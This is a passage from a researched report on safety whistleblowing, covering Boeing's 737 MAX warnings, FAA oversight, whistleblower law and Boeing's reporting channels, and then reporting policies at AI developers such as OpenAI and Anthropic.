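Their position had become harder since 2005, when the FAA created a new delegation system. Previously, these engineers had dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives, and its managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of enquiries the FAA received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that this prevented representatives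 from freely sharing their concerns with the agency. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

That month, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The 29% is at least as troubling, because representatives who are afraid to report pressure can't easily get help with it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which describes the 39% inconsistently, as people who had "experienced" pressure in one place and who had perceived "potential" pressure in another. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, knew about the survey but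 told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

### The warnings in order

The main internal warnings before the first crash were these:

| Date | Warning | Who received it | How it failed | Connection with the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot reacts too slowly to MCAS in a simulator | Boeing engineers and test pilots | It stayed inside Boeing | Direct |
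| From February 2013 | Engineers propose a cross-check on the aircraft's sensors | Managers, then Teal | Managers overruled it | Indirect |
| December 2015 | A representative asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Colleagues | It did not change the design or reach the FAA | Direct |
| June 2016 | A representative and an engineer question MCAS's repeated activation | Colleagues, including test pilots | Colleagues explained it away | Direct |
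| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a sensor alert does not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing's software supplier and a representative | Boeing kept it from the FAA and airlines | Indirect |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson warns about conditions in the factory | The general manager of the 737 program | The manager overruled it | Disputed |

In the 2012 simulator test, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of giving these documents to the FAA and that no rule required it to. The finding should have made Boeing doubt its plan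 to rely on pilots as the safeguard against an MCAS failure, especially after it decided not to tell them that MCAS existed.

In December 2015, a representative asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." It was, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with that design.

Six months later, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabiliser during a flight. A representative asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and what faulty sensor data would do to the system. Boeing's test pilots in particular discounted these concerns. The company reviewed the matter, made minor adjustments and found "No real requirement violation". Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might gradually end up in "a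 large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. This is close to what happened on the Lion Air flight, where MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

Nobody in these exchanges appears to have threatened the people who asked. Colleagues answered them by judging MCAS against the written requirements, and the matter ended there. Teal told the committee's staff that he had relied on the program's engineers, although they did not formally report to him. When he approved the redesign in March 2016, by his account, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

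The alert that failed in 2017 was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had approved software that tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. After discovering this, Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and an authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety, but it would have given confused pilots a clue to what was wrong.

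A Lion Air crew nearly provided another warning the day before the first crash. A mechanic had just fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor, which gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the two cut-off switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several cockpit warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight. The TWA crew near Dulles in 1974 had likewise never heard about another crew's narrow escape. The Lion Air captain could not have named MCAS as the cause, because Boeing had left it out of the manual.

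### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected cross-check

Synthetic airspeed is a computer's estimate of an aircraft's speed. The computer can compare this estimate with the measured speed to detect a bad sensor. Boeing had already put synthetic airspeed on the 787, and Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, wanted it on the MAX too. The committee dates the proposal to 2013, but The Daily Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* dates Ewbank's efforts to 2014. By Ewbank's account in The Daily Herald, managers rejected the idea twice because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and Teal then rejected it for the same reasons. Ewbank resigned in 2015 and returned to Boeing in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020).

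Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash, alleging that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety or quality. "I was willing to stand up for safety and quality," he wrote, but had been unable to have an effect. Boeing passed the complaint to the Justice Department, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019), but declined to confirm publicly that it existed.

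Ewbank's proposal did not warn about MCAS, but The Hill's *Senior Boeing engineer says company failed to implement system to prevent crashes* reports that he argued the system could have detected malfunctioning angle-of-attack sensors and so helped the pilots. He was not sure that it would have prevented the crashes, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*. In a June 2020 letter to the Senate, he said only that it might have. His case is still good evidence of how the training target worked. Any improvement that pilots might have to practise could make Boeing break its promise to Southwest, so the sales contract gave Boeing a reason to reject such proposals, in addition to the usual limits on money and time.

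Ewbank's complaint also came too late to affect the design. An ethics office can investigate how managers behaved in 2013 or 2014, but he had needed someone who could review their technical decision when they made it.

### Ed Pierson and the factory

Edward Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, described the factory's "alarming state" in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019). FlightGlobal reported his testimony that the factory lacked skilled workers, employees were tired, and quality problems had risen by more than 30%. On 9 June 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He wanted Boeing to stop production temporarily.

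Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson said the military would stop work over problems like these, and by his account Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production and rehired retired workers to keep the line moving. Pierson retired in August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and later to the FAA and the NTSB, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Boeing manager to testify at 737 Max hearing as whistleblower*.

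Pierson wanted investigators to find out why the sensors on both aircraft had failed and whether others from the factory had similar defects, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies On Unsafe Conditions At Boeing 737 Factory*. Boeing told KIRO 7 that any link between production problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". The evidence mostly favours Boeing in the Lion Air crash, because the sensor that gave MCAS false readings was a refurbished replacement that a mechanic had fitted the day before. The second crash is less clear, because Ethiopian investigators eventually blamed an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

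Campbell received a senior manager's detailed warning about quality and apparently answered it with a remark about profit. Whether the warning deserved a better answer does not depend on whether the factory contributed to the crashes.

### Between the two crashes

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. A year later, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

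In January 2019 Boeing still maintained that adding MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". It asked the FAA to require only that pilots read about the system. On 1 March the FAA replied that this might not be enough. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed nine days later, and on 13 March the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

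The FAA's engineers had trouble getting their managers to accept their advice about Boeing aircraft. One dispute concerned the risk that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. In 1989 an engine failure of this kind disabled a DC-10's controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The FAA warned Boeing in 1997 that putting new engines on the 737 would require another review of how well the plane's controls were protected.

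In 2016, FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review. In January 2017, an expert panel found that the managers' approach fell below the minimum level of safety the rules required, and the board overseeing the review agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended against the managers' approach.

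The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that FAA managers may overrule their experts, but objects that these managers gave no substantive rebuttal. This is a fair complaint, because the final answer to the specialists' engineering objection was about procedure, even though they had a formal dissent process and had won at each stage of the review.

The committee also describes two disputes over the 787. During its certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's authorised representatives, who decided the batteries did not need one. After two incidents of fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. In the other dispute, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wings from lightning, and made about 40 sets of wings without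 the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Bahrami said manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval. One FAA official thought Boeing was using the finished wings to put pressure on the agency.

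None of these disputes concerned the cause of the MAX crashes, and only the battery engineer's warning had clearly been proved right by the time the committee reported. But they affected what FAA staff expected to happen if they spoke up. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 69% of respondents in the FAA's safety organisation were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed the agency would not address them. Fewer (34%) cited "fear of retribution" as one reason colleagues kept quiet. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, so the figures may overrepresent people with strong views.

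### Scattered knowledge or silenced people

The Joint Authorities Technical Review put much of the blame for MCAS's certification on fragmented information. It concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" but had received the details in pieces, through groups that were not in touch with each other. FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign because it affected their tests, but the staff who dealt with pilot training and the office that oversaw Boeing did not. The panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overwhelm the pilot's controls.

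This explanation fits the MCAS warnings better than one based on intimidation. Employees asked the right questions, and the committee's account of them includes no reprisals. But nobody brought together the slow reaction in the simulator, the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activation and the omission of MCAS from the manual. Diane Vaughan's term "structural secrecy", which Barkett and colleagues borrowed, fits this well. Their claim that the people who raised concerns lost through proper processes fits less well, because no formal process ever considered the MCAS questions together.

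The fragmentation was partly deliberate, though. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim so that it would attract less scrutiny, and the company kept it from pilots. Boeing disputes that it hid anything from regulators. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and had called it "new", and that the 2013 group had decided to keep the name. The committee conceded that Boeing had not hidden MCAS's existence from regulators, but noted that the letter left out the group's plan for describing it externally. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. If so, an engineer who checked only whether MCAS met the rules would have missed the danger.

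The people who asked about MCAS were already willing to put their questions in emails, but they needed someone with the authority and time to look at all the questions together. The authorised representatives needed a direct line to the FAA and a duty to report serious doubts, even when no rule had been broken. Ewbank and Pierson had reached people with authority, who turned them down, so they needed to be able to appeal to someone who was not responsible for the MAX's costs and schedule.

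### What the law offered a Boeing engineer

In 2000, Congress passed an aviation whistleblower law, usually called AIR21. It lets workers who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department, much as nuclear workers can. But until the reform act of December 2020, it covered only employees of airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, and did not mention aircraft manufacturers. A Boeing engineer could have argued that Boeing was an airline's contractor, but the law defined a contractor as a company that performed safety-sensitive work for an airline under contract, and designing a new aircraft did not clearly qualify.

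The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did cover Boeing, because its shares are publicly traded. The act protects employees who report suspected fraud, including fraud against shareholders, so an engineer worried about a sensor would have had to explain how that concern related to fraud.

Even if AIR21 had clearly covered Boeing, it would have protected only people who gave information about a violation of FAA rules or other federal air safety law. The representative who questioned MCAS in June 2016 was right about the danger, but Boeing's review had found no real violation of a requirement.

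## Boeing's reporting channels since the crashes

Boeing's engineers gained clearer legal protection in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The aviation whistleblower law had covered only airlines and their contractors. Section 118 of the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* extended it to companies that hold FAA certificates to design or build aircraft, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A Boeing engineer therefore no longer has to argue that Boeing is an airline's contractor. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, reproduces the new wording in *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*.

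The law still protects only reports of actual or alleged violations of air safety rules, so even today it might not protect the representative who questioned MCAS in 2016. An engineer with a similar worry would be wise to describe it as a possible violation, even if the real objection is that the rules allow something dangerous.

Enforcement also has gaps. *NWC Launches Campaign to Close Loophole in Aviation Whistleblower Safety*, from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, asks the president to make OSHA finish investigations within the 60 days the law allows. It also objects that courts cannot enforce preliminary orders to reinstate dismissed workers. The group says manufacturers such as Boeing have ignored these orders "for decades", which is hard to reconcile with a law that dates from 2000 and has clearly covered manufacturers only since 2020. In 2024 Congress gave the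 FAA the power to fine companies that retaliate, according to Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*. The nuclear regulator had already used such a power for decades.

The 2020 act also protects Boeing's authorised representatives in their work for the FAA. Supervisors at a company that builds airliners may not interfere with that work, for example by threatening representatives or giving them conflicting duties, and can be fined if they do. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid representatives to talk to FAA staff. This would have been useful in 2015 and 2016, when the questions about MCAS stayed among colleagues, though the right to call the FAA helps only if a representative thinks a doubt is serious enough to use it.

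### Speak Up and the other routes

Boeing had started its own reforms before Congress acted. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, an internal website where employees can report concerns in confidence about products, workplace safety, production quality or business ethics. Boeing later told authorised representatives that they could use it to report undue pressure as well. These details come from the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that the 2020 act had ordered. By the time the panel finished its work in February 2024, Boeing staff had several ways to raise a concern:

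| Route | Who could use it | Who dealt with the concern | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Everyone | The manager | Boeing did not consistently enter these concerns in its safety management system |
| Speak Up | Boeing employees | Investigators, who could be managers | Staff doubted its anonymity and did not always hear the outcome |
| ASAP | Members of the machinists' union in Washington state | Boeing, the union and the FAA | Boeing did not have such programs for all its sites and groups of staff |
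| Ombudsperson, from 2022 | Authorised representatives | A neutral adviser | Boeing gave no figures showing whether its measures for representatives worked |

If an inspector uses Speak Up to report that her supervisor signs off unfinished work, Boeing could assign the investigation to a manager in her own reporting chain, who might also help decide her pay, promotion and discipline. The panel found that this possibility made some employees hesitate to report, and it recommended that Boeing make its investigations independent enough for staff to trust them. NASA's confidential system guards against this problem by sending any complaint about a manager's failure to act to someone at least one level above that manager.

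### How the panel reached its findings

The panel had 24 members, according to IAM District 70's *IAM District 751 President Selected to Serve on FAA Safety Panel*. Its members included NASA specialists in safety culture and the manager of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Boeing's two main unions in the Seattle area each had a seat. Jon Holden, president of District 751 of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), held the seat for the union that represents factory workers. Rich Plunkett, a director at the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), held the seat for the union that represents engineers and technical staff.

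Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and the two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with staff from Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from production workers to a member of the board and came from six sites. The panel produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

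This evidence is broad, but it is hard to tell from it how common any problem was. The panel used mainly qualitative methods and did not publish the share of interviewees who distrusted Speak Up or feared retaliation. Its confidentiality agreement with Boeing also kept company documents out of the report. The union members had a reason to favour a larger union role, which the panel recommended. On the other hand, some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made people more guarded. The panel noticed that interviewees asked few questions, and some of its members thought employees saw the exercise as an audit.

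### Why staff preferred to tell a manager

Employees did not know which reporting system to use or when, and most preferred to tell their manager instead. The panel's report treats this as a weakness, but the preference for managers could also be a good sign, because employees who can get a problem fixed by telling their manager don't need a separate reporting system. The nuclear regulator also regards the line manager as the normal first person to tell.

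The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically captured and resolved concerns that employees raised with their managers. If a manager in Renton and another in South Carolina each hear about the same badly written instruction and neither records it, nobody at Boeing can connect the two complaints. Questions about MCAS were scattered in much the same way before the MAX crashes, even though people had put them in emails.

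Interviews showed that many staff did not believe Speak Up, the formal reporting system, was really anonymous. The panel told Boeing to improve the anonymity and explain it better. It also asked for timely feedback on each investigation and its result. Boeing's slogan for the behaviour it wanted was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel observed that the company gave attention to "Speak" and little or none to "Seek" or "Listen".

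In 2021 Boeing gave authorised representatives some new protection by moving the organisation that administers their work away from the design engineers and business units. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some, particularly in decisions about salary and the ranking that determines who is laid off in a downturn. Some representatives reported that their assignments were changed without their asking after they raised concerns. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. A representative's ordinary company supervisor also took part in the yearly audit of the representative's work for the FAA.

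The FAA also created difficulties for the representatives. Its staff told the panel of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the representatives and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. FAA staff also asked representatives for information beyond their official duties, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers. The panel wanted the FAA to stop pressing for this information. Stopping protects representatives from becoming informers against their employer, but the FAA also has to avoid discouraging those who want to volunteer such information, because the greater problem before the crashes was that it heard too little from them.

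The panel calculated that the product safety measure made up about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022, which gave them only a small financial reason to care about product safety. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and promised to track each one to completion (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

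### A safety action program for machinists but not engineers

The panel recommended an ASAP, the kind of joint program airlines use, at every Boeing site. Boeing already had one with the IAM and the FAA in Washington state. In May 2024, the company's annual safety report described a new event review committee in which the three organisations would review safety concerns employees had raised through Speak Up. The collaboration began in 2023, and the union's District 751 represents more than 30,000 production workers, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Working With Union, FAA to Review Employee Safety Reports* (2024). For these workers, the committee answers one of the main objections to Speak Up, because people outside Boeing's management can see how the company handles their reports.

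SPEEA asked for the same arrangement on 31 January 2024. In *Status report*, a memo to the union's director, Plunkett and Anderson (2024) wrote that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict the program and limit union and FAA oversight of Speak Up. Boeing had also declined to sign a letter protecting SPEEA's members from retaliation for speaking up. According to the union, Boeing had last said in the summer of 2022 that it had retaliation under control.

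The memo is SPEEA's account of a negotiation, and in it the union also complains about outsourcing, relocated work and what it calls Boeing's "union containment" policies. SPEEA stood to gain influence from a three-party program. But the panel had just recommended much the same thing, and Boeing had already accepted it for the machinists. It's hard to see why an engineer who questions a design should have less outside protection than a mechanic who makes a mistake.

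By August 2026 Boeing had moved some way towards the union's position. Its contract offer, as published by SPEEA (2026), included a letter committing both sides to "review and implement" a "Bi-Party Speak Up Partnership Event Review Committee" by 30 June 2027. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) described the committee as similar to an ASAP and as a way to raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. The letter is two short paragraphs long and does not specify who will sit on the committee, what happens if the two sides disagree, or what protection a person gets for reporting.

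"Bi-party" means that the FAA is not included. An airline's ASAP includes an FAA member partly because the FAA has to waive its own penalties. Boeing's engineers have less need of that, since they are more likely to fear a poor appraisal than an FAA fine. But without the FAA they have no outside witness, and nobody on the committee can order a change if Boeing and the union disagree about whether a design is safe.

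SPEEA's members rejected the August offer, and more than 88% supported authorising a strike. They ratified a revised four-year contract on 1 October, with 67.6% of the engineers and scientists in favour, according to KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026). It is unclear whether the ratified contract kept the letter about the committee. Even if it did, the committee may not exist until mid-2027, more than three years after SPEEA first asked for one.

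### The door plug and the rise in reports

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely and nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair rivets. Nobody recorded that it had been opened, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had been put back.

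There is no sign that anyone noticed the missing bolts and tried to report them, so the accident does not fit the usual pattern of a silenced warning. In June 2025 the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision in removing parts. It also found that the company's instructions on when to record a removal had been unclear for at least ten years. A good reporting program could have helped with the instructions, because mechanics who are free to admit that they skipped a record after misunderstanding them give the company a reason to rewrite them. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture, only 16 months after the previous panel reported.

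The FAA reacted faster in 2024. In February its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told Boeing to produce a comprehensive plan for improving safety and quality, and in May he spent three hours reviewing it with the company's leaders (FAA (2024)). Boeing had meanwhile introduced weekly compliance checks for every 737 work area, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Commercial Airplanes CEO Shares New Actions to Strengthen Safety*.

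Boeing also announced that Speak Up reports since January were up more than 500% on the year before, which it took as progress towards a culture in which staff do not fear retaliation. That may be partly right, because so many people would not use a channel they were sure was dangerous. But Boeing was urging staff to report at the time, and the accident was in the news every day. The increase could also reflect worse problems in the factories, or concerns that workers had kept to themselves for years.

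Boeing gave its percentage without the share of reports it found justified, which had been a useful check at Millstone, or the share that were anonymous. Both figures would help to separate these explanations. Complaints to the government rose along with internal reports, and the FAA received far more whistleblower reports about Boeing in 2024 than in 2023. The same publicity probably drove both increases, so they are weak evidence of whether staff had come to trust Speak Up.

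### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, became widely known in the months after the door-plug accident. He had left Boeing in 2017 after about three decades there. He said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near wiring, that defective parts had gone missing and might be on aircraft, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems he had tested did not work. He also alleged that managers had retaliated against him for raising such problems. A 2017 FAA review supported part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of dozens of defective parts. Boeing denied retaliating and said it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised.

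Barnett filed his whistleblower complaint with the Labor Department in 2017. OSHA found in Boeing's favour, and he took the case to an administrative law judge. Seven years after he filed, the case had still not reached a hearing. He died in March 2024 in Charleston, where he had been giving evidence to lawyers, and the police concluded that he had taken his own life. His family sued Boeing the following year, and the company settled. No judge ruled on the retaliation claim after a full hearing, so it remains an allegation. His wait for a hearing resembled what nuclear workers faced in the early 1990s.

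Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, publicly alleged in April 2024 that Boeing had not properly measured and filled small gaps where sections of the 787's fuselage meet, which could shorten the aircraft's life, and that workers had forced parts of the 777 into alignment. He said he had raised the problem inside Boeing for years, and that managers had told him to keep quiet, threatened him and moved him off the 787. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had opened an inquiry in March after whistleblowers alleged shortcuts in assembling the two aircraft, according to its *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Salehpour testified before the subcommittee on 17 April, the same day three members of the expert panel appeared before another Senate committee.

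Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the 787's structure inaccurate. It said that it had tested an airframe through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue, and that it strictly prohibited retaliation. The test is substantial evidence, though the dispute is partly about whether production aircraft have larger gaps than Boeing's analysis allows for. Formal dissent procedures are designed for this kind of disagreement. Boeing and Salehpour could have written down the measurements they agreed on and asked someone outside the 787 program to assess the rest. Instead, they exchanged claims in public after Salehpour became convinced that his managers would not listen.

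There were also limits to what Speak Up could have achieved in these two cases. Salehpour's managers already knew who he was and what he thought, so confidentiality would have helped him little. He needed an independent technical answer and job protection. Barnett had left Boeing two years before Speak Up opened.

### Boeing in late 2026

Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal on 10 November 2026 that employees who feel heard, respected and protected ("and I emphasize protected") will keep coming forward. He also warned that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports "might get disconnected", because difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor (Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026)). In the Air Line Pilot Podcast's *Inside Boeing's Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann*, he and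 the president of the Air Line Pilots Association discussed why non-punitive reporting depends on trust.

His advice suits a workforce that prefers to raise concerns with a manager, but it will work only if managers record what they hear, and the panel could not confirm in 2024 that they did. An executive's description of what employees need doesn't show that they have it. The most detailed outside evidence on whether Boeing's staff trust its channels is still the panel's interviews, which are now about three years old.

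One current lawsuit concerns the confidentiality of a human resources complaint rather than a safety report. A former senior pilot who had held chief pilot posts in safety and compliance sued Boeing on 16 September 2026. He alleges that he complained to human resources in May about sexist language from his manager, and that the department forwarded his email to her and read it aloud in front of her. According to the complaint, Boeing put him on a performance plan about two weeks after he reported her and dismissed him in June, nine days before the plan was due to end (Romero (2026), in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*). No court has ruled on his claims. They could still discourage people from using Speak Up, because a mechanic who reads about the case may not distinguish between the departments that promise confidentiality.

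The day before Ruhmann spoke, Boeing's commercial aircraft division announced that it would cut 5% of its workforce. Nothing suggests that the company is using the cuts against people who report problems. But the panel had identified the ranking of staff for layoffs as one of the openings for retaliation. The August contract offer would have ranked SPEEA's members in two grades instead of three, with 20% of them in the lower one.

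## Reporting channels at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline for its staff, the Integrity Line. The next month, news broke that it was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or lose company shares they had already earned. The ban would have covered even facts that were already public (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

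### From the exit agreements to published policies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Two of them came from DeepMind, and about half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things, including two that TechRepublic also reported, an end to non-disparagement agreements and an anonymous route for concerns:

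1. Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns about risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Refrain from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

That October, OpenAI became the first major developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI (2024) told staff they could go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

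The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, began a campaign in July 2025 to get other developers to publish their policies. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with one of 13 pages. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by then, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

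### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff at both companies can report noncompliance anonymously. OpenAI (2026) sets out the rest of its arrangements in detail, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarises Anthropic's:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
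|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct and AI safety concerns, including noncompliance with the framework | Noncompliance with the framework; unpublished policies cover other misconduct |
| Who receives the report | The compliance team, if staff use the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes, and the company can send questions through the hotline | Yes, through a commercial reporting tool |
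| Promised feedback | Deadlines for misconduct reports; for safety concerns, notice that the review has ended | AIWI mentions no deadline |
| Outside checks | None promised | External reviews, with no details |

Anthropic designed its reporting channel to be narrow, and it also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out, knows the framework well and is senior enough to act on a report. But he is also responsible for carrying out the framework, so he may have to judge a complaint about a decision he approved. Complaints about his conduct go to the president, but this only partly solves the problem, because a report that a test was inadequate may not mention him.

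OpenAI's policy covers much more, including contractors and ordinary workplace misconduct. It also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's attorney general, without informing the company. After closing a retaliation or harassment case, OpenAI may check on the person 30 to 45 days later.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". At a nuclear plant, a lukewarm appraisal can count as retaliation. A manager who uses a bad appraisal to punish someone will call it honest, so applying the exclusion correctly depends on how well the investigator tests that claim.

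### An unfinished test before a launch

A hypothetical researcher at OpenAI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks. On Monday she learns that the company will release a model on Thursday, although a test she believes the framework requires is still running. Her team leader tells her the earlier results are good enough.

Suppose an OpenAI employee reports a concern about a test to the company's Integrity Line without giving her name. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that might identify her, but if only four people knew about the test, her team leader may still guess who she is. The compliance team discusses her report with subject experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If so, the team can leave the decision with them. Otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the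 board's safety committee.

OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell her when the review ends, but sets no deadline and does not commit to delaying the launch. AIWI found no appeal process in the policy and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's committee.

A researcher reporting a safety problem at OpenAI might do better to describe it as misconduct, a category that includes intentional violations of AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, except in unusual circumstances, gives an update within 30 days, though neither deadline guarantees an answer within days. AIWI praised these deadlines as one of the new policy's main improvements, but OpenAI lists them only under misconduct. It therefore promises less to a researcher who thinks her colleagues made an honest mistake than to one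 who accuses them of breaking the rules on purpose.

OpenAI's reviewers ask a sensible question. It would have exposed the failure on the night before the Challenger launch, when nobody told the shuttle program's manager about the engineers' objections. It is less useful when the right people have heard about a risk and accepted it, as NASA headquarters had the previous August. The researcher then needs a reasoned answer and a right of appeal, as in NASA's formal dissent process.

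### What California requires

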